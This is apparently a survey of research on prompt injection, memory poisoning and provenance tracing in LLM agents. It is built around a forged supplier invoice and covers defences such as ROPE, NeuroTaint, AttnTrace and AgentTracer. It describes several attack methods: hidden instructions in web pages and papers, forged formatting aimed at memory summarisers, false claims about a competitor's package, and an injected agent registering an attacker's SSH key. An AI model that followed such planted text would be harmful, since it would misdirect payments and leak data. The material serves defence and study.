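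These percentages are weak evidence of how often deployed agents go wrong, because the tasks deliberately mixed good and bad sources and the models were open ones with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters, much weaker than today's leading agents. The source marker was also only a line of text in the prompt, so the audit did not test whether a model can track what really came from a search, a memory or a tool.

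A more serious problem is that people disagree about how to apply authorisation rules. Three outside annotators relabelled the inputs for 300 targets using a written guide, and all three chose the same label only 67.1% of the time. Their consensus matched the researchers' labels 78.9% of the time. Agreement was higher, at 85.4%, on the simpler question of whether an input was Invalid. Liao and colleagues had already excluded tasks with ambiguous goals or several acceptable answers, so a firm should expect more disagreement about its own cases.

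### Bending a judgement without a command

An attacker can also change a decision without giving an order or supplying an argument. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reviews scientific papers. One submission says that leading experts regard it as the best work in the field. The agent has to read the submission, and although that sentence contains no instruction, it makes the review too favourable.

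Qu and colleagues compare an agent to a compiler, the software that turns a program into operations a machine can run. A compiler is correct if the result behaves as the program specifies. They want a similar standard for the whole path from a user's request to its effects, which they call intent-to-execution integrity. It requires four properties at once:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
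| Instruction integrity | Every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user |
| Data flow integrity | Data reaches only the destinations that its source permits |
| Judgment integrity | Irrelevant material does not change the agent's decisions |
| Tool integrity | Add-on software does only what it declares |

They argue that these four properties are enough because an agent only reasons, constructs tool calls and runs them. Judgment integrity protects the reasoning, and tool integrity protects the running. The other two properties cover the two ways that constructing a call can go wrong, which are an action the user never wanted and data in the wrong place.

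The formula for judgment integrity is

```
J(q, d ⊕ δ)  =  J(q, d)
```

Here q is the user's request, d is the material the agent must read, and J is the decision, such as a review score. The symbol δ is any added text that would not change a correct reasoner's answer, and ⊕ means adding it to the material. For example, praise for a paper does not change the quality of its research, so adding it should not change the score.

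Qu and colleagues credit CaMeL with fully enforcing instruction integrity and data flow integrity, which is generous given the leaks Garby and colleagues found. They give it no credit for judgment integrity. CaMeL could correctly label the inflated score as coming from an untrusted paper and send it to the right editor, but the review would still be biased. The paper also can't be isolated from the agent's reasoning, because it is the evidence the agent needs for the review.

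One objection is that judgment integrity is too vague to be useful. Qu and colleagues reply that it is harder to define than the other properties, and that this is a reason to name it. The formula suggests a practical test when the added text is clearly irrelevant. An investigator can delete the praise, rerun the review several times and compare the scores. But someone has to know what is irrelevant, and a claim about expert opinion might be fair evidence in another task, such as choosing a plumber. The formula also seems to leave out false statements that would matter if they were true. For example, a careful shopper who reads a false claim that a product has been discontinued will reasonably buy another one.

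### A false claim about a competitor

*Standing, Not Truth* studies this kind of falsehood. In its main example, a coding agent had to choose between two software packages from a public registry. The publisher of the first package had falsely written in its description that development of the second had stopped and that the first was its maintained successor. The second package's latest release was 14 months newer, and it had 69 times as many weekly downloads, but the agent installed the first.

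Most defences would find nothing wrong here. The publisher wrote the description under its own account, so the source is genuine. A description ought to influence which package the agent picks, and the user did ask for a package. The remaining question is whether the publisher was entitled to make that claim about somebody else's package. The paper calls this entitlement standing, and its rule is short:

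```
admissible  if the speaker is the subject of the claim
admissible  if the platform has designated the speaker
            for this kind of claim
otherwise not admissible
```

A publisher may therefore describe its own package, and the registry may mark any package as deprecated, but a publisher may not declare another publisher's package deprecated. The software has to identify who is making a claim, whose package it concerns and what kind of claim it is, but it doesn't have to decide whether the claim is true.

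In 144 trials with two models, the false sentence changed the agent's choice 131 times. Deleting such sentences from entries that failed the standing check stopped 130 of those attacks and changed none of 348 ordinary selections. On 13 other models, the attack's success rate ranged from zero in 24 trials on GPT-5.5 to 87.5% on the most vulnerable model, and it worked in 10 of 24 trials on Claude Opus 5. Across all 13, 10.3% of the successful attacks still worked after the sentence was deleted.

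A gentler remedy would be to keep the sentence and tell the model who wrote it. The researchers tried several versions with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite:

| What the software did | Attacks that still worked, of 72 | Ordinary selections changed |
|---|---|---|
| Presented the description as the publisher's own statement | 72 | 6.2% |
| Also warned that nobody had checked such statements | 51 | 9.3% |
| Put a disclaimer around the false sentence | 3 | 2.8% |
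| Deleted the sentence | 0 | 2.6% |

With the first version, the model repeated that the publisher had made the claim and then reasoned as though it were true. With the disclaimer, it sometimes mistook the platform's label for an official warning about the honest package. A valid digital signature did not help either. Of 72 attacks using signed packages, 69 worked, and in half of the replies the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. Together with the partial discounting that Liao and colleagues measured, this is good evidence that software should enforce authority rather than just inform the model about it.

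Standing has limits. A publisher can still lie about its own package, and an attacker can plant a misleading criterion for choosing that isn't about any particular package. The check would also remove a truthful security warning about someone else's package unless the platform had designated the person who wrote it, and somebody has to decide who gets that status. Turning prose into claims is also unreliable. Two models flagged similar shares of ordinary listings, but they agreed on only two of the eight entries that either one flagged.

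For the invoice, checking a source's standing protects the firm less than its own rule that bank details come only from the directory. Marlow is entitled to speak about its own bank details, so a message from its real mailbox would pass the standing check even if a thief had taken over the mailbox. The firm's rule would still stop the payment.

### Checking an action against the request

Agents also make choices that nobody authorised when there is no attacker. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is asked to request $30 from Daniel but pays him instead. The paper's guardrail, ProvenanceGuard, makes three checks before any call that would change something outside the agent. It checks that the tool is relevant to the current part of the task, then that the arguments follow from evidence in the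 request or earlier results. Finally, a language model that has not seen the proposed action decides whether the evidence supports more than one reasonable action. If a user says only "handle it" about a request for payment, the agent could pay or decline, so the guardrail stops the agent and the user can clarify.

She and her colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with a simple judge, a language model asked only whether the action matched the request, and averaged the results over ten models. On 148 faulty runs, most of which involved vague requests, ProvenanceGuard missed 1.8% and the judge missed 42.9%. On 62 faulty runs from a broader set of office tasks, ProvenanceGuard missed 17.3% and the judge missed 32.1%. ProvenanceGuard also interrupted fewer successful office runs (12.8% compared with 30.5%). On 35 runs where the agent had done nothing wrong, it intervened slightly more often than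 the judge (14.3% compared with 10.1%), but that sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

None of these tests included an attacker. The second check accepts evidence from any source, so it would accept 9082, which appears in the invoice email. The third check might still stop the payment, since the directory lists 4417 and the email lists 9082. But if the directory had no entry for Marlow, the forged number would be the only one left and could pass. ProvenanceGuard also doesn't check free text such as the body of an email, and it compares each action with the agent's own plan, which may already have departed from the request.

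### "Do what this file says"

Authorisation rules are hardest to apply when the user lets outside data decide what the agent does. A user might tell an agent to follow the instructions in a file, or to pay the account listed on a bill. Letting the document decide also gives control to anyone who can edit it, but the agent can't do the job otherwise. Such requests are common, at least in tests. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used 117 tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. In 56 of them the user left an argument for the agent to find, and in another 14 the user left the action itself open.

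Qu and colleagues reply that outside instructions are authorised when the user delegates to them, but only "within the delegated scope". Someone who tells an agent to follow a recipe has not permitted it to email their bank statements, whatever the recipe contains. This rule limits the damage, but it would not have stopped the two successful attacks on Randori. The user had asked the agent to follow a file's payment instructions, so the thief's payment was within scope.

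Ma and colleagues try to make delegation depend on who wrote the text. Before their system, ROPE, lets the agent read anything from outside, a separate model reads the user's request and picks a rule for each sensitive argument. One rule accepts only values that appear in the request. Another also accepts values from a sender whom the user named and the mail system has authenticated, and a third also accepts values from the user's protected records. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary software checks that each value appears in full in a permitted source. Rewording the injection does not make a forbidden value pass this check, as with other fixed rules about sources.

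With ROPE, an agent can follow instructions in an email from John if the mail system can confirm that John sent it. The agent doesn't extend this trust to an unsigned file or web page, even one the user names, because anyone might have changed it.

For the Marlow payment, the result would depend on the rule. If the account number had to come from the request or the firm's records, ROPE would accept only 4417. If it could come from an authenticated sender, ROPE would accept 9082 in an email from Marlow's real mailbox but not in one from a lookalike address. The request "Pay the March invoice from Marlow Paper" doesn't specify which rule the user wants. The firm can avoid leaving that choice to a model by setting a default rule that the model may tighten but not loosen.

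With ROPE, at most 0.3% of AgentDyn attacks succeeded on each of four models. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks using ROPE and 46.7% without a defence. Ma and colleagues also tested fixed rules on GPT-4o-mini. Requiring every value to appear in the request reduced completion to 18.3%. Accepting any value the agent had seen gave 35.0% completion but let 30.6% of attacks succeed. Adapting the rules to each request therefore allowed about as many tasks to be completed as the looser fixed rule, with far fewer successful attacks. This required a good model to choose the rules. ROPE normally used Claude Opus 4.8, which loosened two of the default rules across AgentDyn's 60 tasks. When Gemini 3 Flash chose the rules, it loosened 67, and 5.8% of attacks succeeded.

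ROPE's refusals show that requiring a known author can block legitimate tasks. In one test without an attack, the user asked the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it as the bill instructed. The payee's account number appeared only in the bill, which had no verified author, so ROPE refused the payment. Of the 96 failed runs without an attack in which ROPE had refused a call, 83 were like this. Seven attacks still succeeded because the rules allowed a sensitive argument to come from anything the agent had read.

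Ma and colleagues, like Garby and colleagues, accept that a check on sources cannot catch a forged account number in a bill the user has chosen to trust. Having a language model guess what the user intended would put it back into the decision. A more detailed request or a bill signed by the electricity company would help. Supporters of authorisation rules can accept this limit. If the user allowed an unsigned bill to choose the payee, the agent followed its rules even when it paid a thief, and the firm should change what its users may delegate. For example, it could require finance staff to confirm a supplier's new bank details before the agent pays.

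## Can influence be traced when no text is copied?

When an agent copies an account number, software can easily enforce a rule that bank details must come from the directory, by searching the permitted sources for the same digits. But language models also paraphrase, summarise and act on advice, which may leave nothing to search for. The first disagreement among the four views is whether anyone can still connect an action to a source after the text has passed through a model.

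The Marlow payment involves both kinds of influence. The agent copied the digits 9082 from the invoice email, and it took advice from the old note without copying any of its text.

### Three routes from source to sink

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes three routes from a source (where outside content enters the agent) to a sink (a tool call with consequences). It illustrates each route with a test case. The paper's software, NeuroTaint, audits runs after they finish.

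In the first case, the agent rewrites the content. For example, a research agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to rewrite a confidential patient note in polished language and include it in a memo. The memo reveals the patient's diagnosis and treatment without copying a sentence from the note.

In the second, outside text changes a decision. An agent normally passes its search results to a tool that runs code. One search result describes a new compliance procedure that requires all results to be sent to an outside address first. The agent switches tools and sends its research there. Cai and colleagues present this as influence that leaves no trace in the call's contents, but the agent did copy the attacker's address, so a simple text search could have found the link. The Marlow note is a clearer example of influence without copying, since none of its words or digits appear in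 the payment.

The third route is the agent's memory. An agent stores a confidential revenue forecast, and three days later a user asks it for an operations report. The agent retrieves the stored note and puts the figure in the report. A log of the second session alone would include the note but not the original document.

### How NeuroTaint works

NeuroTaint records each tool call as a node in a graph and labels the edges with the outside sources involved. When the agent writes to memory, the software saves the labels alongside the stored value. It also saves the whole graph at the end of a session and reloads it at the start of the next. When the agent makes a sink call, the software gathers every outside source with a path to that call. Retrieving a tainted note does not raise an alarm on its own.

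It first checks whether any of those sources' content appears in the call. The cheapest method is to look for a random identifier that the software attached to the source when the agent read it. The next is to measure shared wording:

```
overlap  =  length of the longest shared sequence
            ÷  length of the shorter text
```

An overlap of 0.15 is normally enough, so a 40-character argument needs to share only six characters with the source. To catch paraphrases, the software then converts both texts into vectors that represent their meaning and compares the vectors. It also repeats this comparison on small pieces of the source, because one planted sentence has little effect on the vector for a long page.

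If nothing matches, NeuroTaint runs a counterfactual check. It gives a language model the agent's original history and a second version in which a neutral line, such as "No relevant information found," replaces the suspect source. The model judges whether the agent would still have made the call in the second version. This judgment is a prediction, because NeuroTaint doesn't rerun the agent's own model as a true counterfactual test would. The judging model might correctly predict what a sensible agent would do and still be wrong about this particular agent.

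In the Marlow case, NeuroTaint would probably miss the note's influence because of the order of its checks. The digits 9082 match the invoice email, so NeuroTaint would report the email and skip the counterfactual check, the only one likely to find that influence.

### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues knew of no benchmark that labelled influence from source to sink, so they built TaintBench. It has 20 scenarios for each of 20 agent frameworks, and in half of the scenarios outside content is meant to influence the sink. They compared NeuroTaint with Microsoft's FIDES.

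They scored both by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases found):

```
F1  =  2 × precision × recall  ÷  (precision + recall)

NeuroTaint:  precision 0.921, recall 0.935, F1 0.928
FIDES:       precision 0.505, recall 0.540, F1 0.522
```

Grouping the benchmark's smaller categories by route gives these totals:

| Type of scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
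|---|---|---|---|
| Copied or rewritten content | 130 | 122 | 86 |
| Changed decision | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Memory reused in a later session or by another agent | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| No influence, so any alarm is false | 200 | 16 | 106 |

Most of NeuroTaint's misses were cases in which the agent had rewritten the content several times. Its false alarms are more worrying for an accounts department, where emails from suppliers are often about the same few things. NeuroTaint flagged all 14 scenarios in which the agent's output was on the same topic as an outside source but did not derive from it. A shared topic can look like a paraphrase, and once the software finds a match, it doesn't run the counterfactual check that might have cleared the source. In their survey of agent tracing, Wang and colleagues record a possible flow of content without established support as a "candidate" link, which would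 be a sensible way to treat these matches.

### How fair the comparison is

FIDES would have had a higher F1 score if it had flagged every scenario, with a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. As tested, it flagged 54% of the scenarios with influence and 53% of those without, so its alarms gave almost no information about influence. This is not surprising, because Microsoft's researchers designed FIDES to block calls that break a rule. For that purpose, a possible path from a web page to a report can be reason enough to intervene, but an auditor needs to know whether anything harmful passed from the page to the report.

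FIDES also flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which suggests that some of the gap comes from how the researchers connected FIDES to the frameworks. The two systems scored almost the same on two older benchmarks, which label unsafe actions rather than influence. Both scored 0.760 on a subset of ToolEmu, and NeuroTaint scored 0.994 and FIDES 0.993 on the basic version of InjecAgent.

Cai and colleagues built both the benchmark and the winning system. Two of them reviewed every scenario's label before the comparison, a reasonable precaution, but the labels record what each scenario was meant to do, not whether the source changed the agent's behaviour in a particular run. When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547. The paper suggests that stronger models stop some attacks before they reach the sink, in which case NeuroTaint was right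 not to flag some of the runs counted as misses.

Another concern is that Cai and colleagues raised the required overlap from 0.15 to 0.40 for changed decisions, and the required similarity in meaning from 0.60 to 0.95 under what they call "safe-control policies". If the 0.95 threshold applied only to scenarios known to be harmless, it would have prevented false alarms by using information that a real investigator lacks.

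They also excluded attacks hidden in images or in disguised characters, although many suppliers send invoices as scans. Still, the audit adds only about a quarter of a second per step, so a firm could use it routinely to list suspect inputs. The 37 changed decisions it found are weaker evidence than they look, because they mainly show that a judge model usually agreed with the scenarios' designers about what had influenced the agent.

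### How a note loses its origin

Many agents use a language model to condense what they read into short notes, a step called consolidation, which can lose track of the source. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, give the example of a web page that recommends resuming a certain workflow when setting up monitors. The agent's note describes this as the user's own workflow, so in a later task the web page's suggestion looks like the user's habit.

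An attack that fails today can still leave behind a note that presents outside text as the user's history or something similarly authoritative. In one set of tests by Xu and colleagues, in which a small model wrote the notes, 99% of the notes did this, although only 8.3% of the attacks succeeded.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, used 350 pairs of conversations to isolate the effect of a claim's source. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, such as that the user lives in Seattle, but it came from the user in one and from an unauthorised source in the other. The researchers tested seven consolidation methods with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some notes gave an outside claim more authority than its source allowed. The other combination avoided this error only by storing no outside claims.

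The problem was less frequent than that headline figure suggests. On average, 17.8% of the outside claims gained authority, mostly because the models stored only 26.0% of them. About two-thirds of the stored claims gained authority. When Zhan and colleagues' instructions required the model to store the claim, 55.8% of claims gained authority. This fell to 9.9% when the instructions also required the model to preserve who was speaking, how certain they were and whether the user had agreed.

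Notes can go wrong without an attacker. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, ten tentative remarks, such as one that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to admin. Both products recorded all ten as firm facts, whereas a system that stored the original words never did. Kwon also tested a real promotion that was later revoked. Both products updated their notes if the revocation came up in the same conversation. If it happened elsewhere, the old fact remained, and an agent using it wrongly granted 11 of 16 access requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. The tests were small, but they match the innocent version of the Marlow story, in which finance staff corrected the directory and nobody corrected the note.

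Kwon then varied the wording of the false claim about Alice. When the memory stated the claim without hedging, five models wrongly granted 81% of requests. Attributing it with "a user states" made no difference on three of the models, but adding "probably" cut wrongful grants to between 0% and 40%. The note about Marlow has no such hedge, so adding "from an email" might not have made the agent much more cautious.

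### Attempts to poison memory in real products

Memory poisoning means planting false facts or instructions in what an agent remembers. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant promotional memories. Companies typically hid the prompts behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a pre-filled request to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source.

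Every case involved a real business rather than a criminal group. Microsoft counted attempts, and their effect varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft could no longer reproduce several of the behaviours that people had reported in Copilot.

When a user clicks a link that supplies a prompt, the text arrives in the user's own input box, so a system that labels text only by where it arrived would mark it as the user's request. To label it correctly, the assistant has to record that the link supplied the words. Otherwise, even a complete, signed log that accurately records the prompt's arrival in the input box would be misleading about where the words came from.

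The other evidence is a demonstration on a commercial platform. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, describes an attack on a travel assistant built with Amazon Bedrock Agents. Acting as a user, the researchers asked the assistant to read a web page about national parks. Hidden text on the page targeted the model that summarises each session for memory, using forged formatting to look like part of that model's instructions. The text had no effect during the conversation itself.

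Bedrock inserts these summaries into the system instructions of later sessions, so text from a stranger's web page moved from the least trusted part of the context to the most trusted. When the user returned days later to book a trip, the assistant booked it and also sent the details to the attacker's server.

Unit 42 left Amazon's guardrails switched off and did not consider the attack a vulnerability in Bedrock itself. Amazon replied that customers could easily prevent it by turning on the guardrails for prompt attacks. The demonstration shows that the attack works on a minimally protected agent, but not how often attackers use it.

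### What storing the origin would require

Xu and colleagues propose keeping six fields with every memory. If last summer's email about Marlow had been hostile, the record for the note would look roughly like this:

| Field | Entry for the old note |
|---|---|
| Content | "Marlow is changing banks. Take details from the invoice, not the directory." |
| Source | An email received last summer |
| Trust level | External |
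| History | Summarised by the agent during an earlier task |
| Risk | Can affect payments |
| Derived from outside content? | Yes |

The model writes only the content, and software outside it fills in the other fields, so a note gains no authority by containing the words "confirmed by the user". As with other source labels, a claim can have no more authority than its least trusted source, unless there is a recorded confirmation by the user for the same action and target. Payments always require such a confirmation in this scheme, so the note could remain as background but could not justify a payment to 9082.

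Applying the rule to each claim separately matters. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) reports that task success fell to about 5% when Zhan and colleagues gave each memory the lowest authority of any source in the conversation. Motwani found a milder version of the same problem when software merged a user's statement with an outside note on the same topic. The user's statement became untrusted too, and some models then asked for it again. Gemini 3.8 Flash consulted the user 155 times, and 80 of those consultations concerned a detail the user had already supplied.

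Later stages of the software also have to preserve these fields. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a memory system in which consolidation rebuilt each note's metadata from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped any others. The developers now run an automatic test for such losses. Access to the memory store also has to be restricted. In Amazon's AgentCore, Unit 42 found that an automatically created role exposed agents' memory to other agents.

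When Xu and colleagues removed 20% of the provenance fields, their system still blocked every attack because it treats missing information as untrusted. However, it completed only 81.4% of legitimate actions. Forged fields were more dangerous, with 8.8% of attacks succeeding when 10% of confirmations were forged.

### Labels a model can ignore

Motwani tested whether it is enough to display the labels to the model. Six models worked through 60 simulated office sessions, including requests to pay invoices, with 150 planted memories per model. In the enforced version, software stopped untrusted memories from triggering an action unless a simulated user approved:

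| Planted memories that later caused a wrong action | No labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Labels alone were nearly sufficient for four models, a better result than Kwon's tests of older models would suggest. But a firm can't assume that its next model will follow the labels. Enforcement interrupted users even without an attacker, because the agent had to consult the user once about each legitimate outside fact it came to rely on. This happened in 14% of requests in this test. The planted memories were also simple and had not been adapted to the defence.

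Zhan and colleagues achieved similar security by having software trace each memory to the message it came from and label it accordingly. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while the success rate on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%.

Recording the source of each memory also helps after an attack. When Motwani withdrew the malicious documents at the end of the test, between 67% and 93% of the planted memories that a model had saved remained if they had no source labels, while none remained if they were labelled. Motwani did not measure how many legitimate notes were also removed. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) also found that summaries can survive after the original text is deleted, so deleting the original is not enough.

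### Where this leaves the four views

Supporters of complete records need logs that cover more than one session. A log of the Marlow payment alone would begin with a note that seems to be the agent's own. To trace the note further, the firm would need a record of when the agent wrote it and what input the summarising model was given. This is feasible, since Bedrock can already log every prompt and response, along with memory operations. The firm could use these logs to trace the note to last summer's email, but they would not establish that the note affected the payment.

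Source labels work well for stored notes if they stay attached. They can even cover a decision that the email changed, if the software marks everything the agent does after reading it as untrusted. That mark is a defensible basis for blocking a payment, but it is a poor explanation of the payment because it would also appear on payments that the email did not affect, much like FIDES's 106 false alarms.

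The best reason to use counterfactual tests is that an input can change a decision without leaving any copied text to find. These tests are harder to run when the influence is delayed. The firm would have to rerun the payment without the note, then rerun last summer's summary without the email to see whether the agent would still have written the note. Each rerun needs the original context and possibly the original model. NeuroTaint instead has a judge model predict the result, so its findings are leads for an investigator to test.

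Authorisation rules depend least on tracing influence. If account numbers must come from the directory, the software can reject 9082 without knowing whether the email, the note or both influenced the agent. A second source also helped the models. When Kwon gave three of them an authoritative directory to check a false memory against, they made no wrongful grants. In all 990 cases in Motwani's tests where a model had both a trusted and an untrusted entry and used one of them, it used the trusted one.

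The Marlow note is harder to deal with because it advised the agent not to use the directory. Software that enforces the rule outside the model would ignore that advice. But if a note influences whether the agent pays at all, or which tool it uses, there may be no account number to check. The firm then has to know who was behind the note before it can decide whether the note had any authority.

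## Can an attack be reconstructed from logs and the agent's reasoning?

An investigator usually starts with the damage and works backwards. The firm knows that £4,200 went to account 9082. Suppose it also has a full log of the run, including the reasoning the model wrote before each tool call. It wants to find the text that led the agent to that account and the point where that text entered the context. Some tools score every passage by its contribution to a single output. Others try to reconstruct the whole series of actions that followed an injection. The best of these relies on the agent's written reasoning, which may be wrong.

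### Scoring passages by their contribution

Context traceback means finding the passages in a model's context that contributed most to an output. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Google's AI search summaries, which once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because the model had drawn on a joke from Reddit. Traceback in this case would mean finding the joke, given only the bad answer and the pages used to produce it.

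One simple test gives the model a single passage at a time, with the rest of the context removed, and measures how likely the model is to produce the same output. This works for a planted order that is effective alone, but it can miss a passage that matters only in combination with others. The old Marlow note is a passage of that kind. Suppose the agent pays 9082 whenever it has the invoice email, unless it also has the directory and lacks the note. The note contains no account number, so it scores zero when tested alone. Shapley values do give it some of the responsibility, because they average over every order of adding the passages:

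```
Order of adding             Email adds   Directory adds   Note adds
email, directory, note          1             −1              1
email, note, directory          1              0              0
directory, email, note          0              0              1
directory, note, email          1              0              0
note, email, directory          1              0              0
note, directory, email          1              0              0

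Shapley value                  5/6           −1/6            1/3
```

The directory's value is negative because it made a payment to 9082 less likely.

Calculating these values for hundreds of passages takes too long, so TracLLM searches in groups. Suppose the agent read 200 passages and the investigator wants the five that mattered most. TracLLM divides the passages into eight groups of 25, scores each group, discards the lowest three and halves the other five. It then scores the ten new groups, keeps the best five, and repeats the process until each remaining group is a single passage.

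TracLLM also averages only each passage's largest contributions, such as the top 20%, because a passage may matter in just a few of the orders. Keeping only the largest of the six contributions above would raise the note's score from 1/3 to 1. TracLLM can also combine several scoring methods by giving each passage its highest score from any of them.

Wang and colleagues prove that this search, with Shapley values, finds the responsible passages when any one of them is enough to produce the output or when the output requires all of them. For the proof to apply, the investigator must ask for at least as many passages as there are to find. The Marlow payment fits neither situation, because the note mattered only when the directory was also present.

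### Using the model's attention instead

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same university, avoids most of this computation by using the model's attention weights between the output and each token of the context. The plain average over a passage is a poor measure of its influence because attention tends to collect on a few tokens, such as full stops, and averaging hides the useful signal. Also, if two passages contain the same instruction, the model's attention is split between them and each looks less important.

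AttnTrace therefore averages only the five tokens in each passage that received the most attention. It also repeats the calculation on 30 random samples, each with 40% of the passages, so that copies of an order appear together less often:

```
score in one sample  =  average attention on the passage's top 5 tokens
                        (0 if the sample leaves the passage out)

final score          =  sum of the 30 scores ÷ 30
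```

Both papers used the same tests. In the first, the researchers planted an order to give a wrong answer at five places in long documents, which averaged between about 10,600 and 18,400 words. In the second, they planted false facts in a database that the model searched. Each method had to name five passages, and its precision is the share of those that the researchers had planted. These are the results with Llama 3.1 8B, with ranges across three datasets:

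| Method | Planted orders: precision | Seconds | Planted false facts: precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One passage at a time | 94–98% | 4–5 | 74–87% | 2 |
| Removing one passage at a time | 17–21% | 182–464 | 24–34% | 19–33 |
| Ordinary Shapley values | 68–79% | 418–1,043 | 71–82% | 108–152 |
| TracLLM | 94–98% | 359–645 | 78–89% | 96–144 |
| AttnTrace | 96–99% | 19–44 | 89–96% | 6–9 |

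Removing one passage at a time did badly because four other copies of the order remained. This is the same problem as the forger's two emails, on a larger scale. The simplest test did surprisingly well on planted orders, matching TracLLM almost exactly with about a hundredth of the computation. The main reason to use the more elaborate methods is therefore to trace false facts and passages that work together. In a separate test where an attack needed two passages, AttnTrace found 98% to 99% of those passages.

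An investigator cannot see the attention weights of a commercial model such as GPT-5, so AttnTrace uses those of an open model instead. Using Llama 3.1 8B to trace GPT-5's outputs, it found 92% of the passages with planted instructions. Llama's attention is not direct evidence of what GPT-5 did, but the result is much more convincing because deleting the five passages AttnTrace identified reduced the attack's success rate from 60% to zero.

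AttnTrace also works on realistic material. A Nikkei investigation found that researchers at 14 universities hid instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini review one paper with hidden instructions, and it strongly recommended acceptance. AttnTrace took 36 seconds to search the paper's 18,350 words and ranked the passage with the hidden instruction first. Wang and colleagues also report good results on a healthcare agent whose memory contained three poisoned entries, and against an attacker who designed text to evade AttnTrace.

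A high score does not show that a passage is malicious. These tools return five passages whether or not anybody attacked the agent, and a genuine invoice would score as highly as a forged one. Each score also explains only one output, while an injected agent may take several harmful actions over a long run.

### Rebuilding the chain of actions

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a run. A user asks an agent to download a software release from a website and upload it to a GitHub repository, but the release page contains a planted instruction. The agent does the job, but it also registers an SSH key that the attacker controls, reads the user's email, verifies the GitHub account and clears its working memory. The legitimate and malicious steps alternate in the log.

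Suppose the firm notices only that the agent cleared its memory. That call has no arguments, so software that follows copied values could not connect it to the earlier steps, and the attacker's key would stay in place. AgentTracer searches for the rest of the chain in four stages.

The software first shortens the log. It finds the most recent tool call that matches the bad event and keeps only the section from the last user request before that call to the call itself. If it finds no attack there, it tries the next earlier match. It also drops failed calls and the reasoning behind them, which simplifies the graph but can hide a blocked first attempt.

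Next, it links the remaining calls. A language model reads the reasoning that the agent wrote before each call and extracts a triple:

```
r = ⟨S, A, T⟩

S = the sources that the reasoning gives as grounds
A = the intended action
T = what the action should produce
```

The software matches each triple to a successful call, then draws an edge from every source to every result. In the GitHub example, the agent might have written, "The release page asks for a verified account, so I'll look for the code in the inbox." AgentTracer would connect the release page to the emails, even though the email tool received no data from the page.

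The third stage marks the calls that the user did not authorise. AgentTracer turns the request into a list of permitted steps and adds the steps it implies, using a knowledge base of 11 kinds of operation. For example, a request to send a report implicitly allows the agent to find and read the report. The software then checks each call's action, its target and any constraints, such as an amount or a required confirmation. It marks a call as misaligned if the call fails at least one of these checks for every permitted step it might belong to.

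This stage allows limited delegation. The instruction "Pay the bill in bill.txt" lets the file supply the payee and the amount. If the user tells the agent to configure a system according to a manual, the manual may determine the steps, but a spreadsheet that the manual mentions may supply only data.

Finally, AgentTracer starts at the bad event and follows misaligned edges backwards until there are no more. If the chain begins at a web page, email or other outside resource, AgentTracer reports that resource as the source of the injection and the log line where it entered the context as the injection point. Otherwise, it does not report an injection.

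For the Marlow payment, the result would depend on the third stage. "Pay the March invoice" can reasonably be read as permission to take the account number from the invoice. AgentTracer would then treat the payment as authorised and report no injection, even if a forger had altered the number. If the list of permitted steps included the firm's rule that bank details come from the directory, the payment would violate that rule, and AgentTracer would trace it back to the email or the note, whichever the agent had given as its grounds in its reasoning.

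A trace that led to the note would have to continue into last summer's session. Yao and colleagues tested this kind of tracing on 45 cross-session attacks and found the correct injection point in more than 85% of them, but they consider the sample too small for a general conclusion.

### How well AgentTracer works

To test the system, they ran attacks from two benchmarks, AgentDyn and InjecAgent, and took 300 logs of successful attacks from each. They mixed these with five months of ordinary agent records, which contained 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls. Ordinary calls outnumbered the calls in a typical attack by about 3,000 to one.

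| | AgentDyn | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 98.67% | 96.00% |
| Injection point exactly right | 93.33% | 95.00% |
| Share of the attack's calls that AgentTracer recovered | 89.24% | 91.25% |
| Share of recovered calls that belonged to the attack | 91.11% | 96.00% |

The averages are 94.17% for injection-point accuracy and 93.56% for the last measure, which the paper calls path precision.

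On a separate sample of 100 attacks, AgentTracer located 94% of the injection points, while seven other systems located between 40% and 76%. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, working from the raw logs, located 70%. NeuroTaint, the audit software by Cai and colleagues, detected 98% of the attacks but located only 40% of the injection points. AgentArmor, the best of the earlier systems at locating injection points, recovered 94% of the calls in each attack, compared with 88% for AgentTracer, but nearly half of the calls in its reconstructed chains were not part of the attack. Yao and colleagues had to rebuild some of these systems from their published descriptions, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

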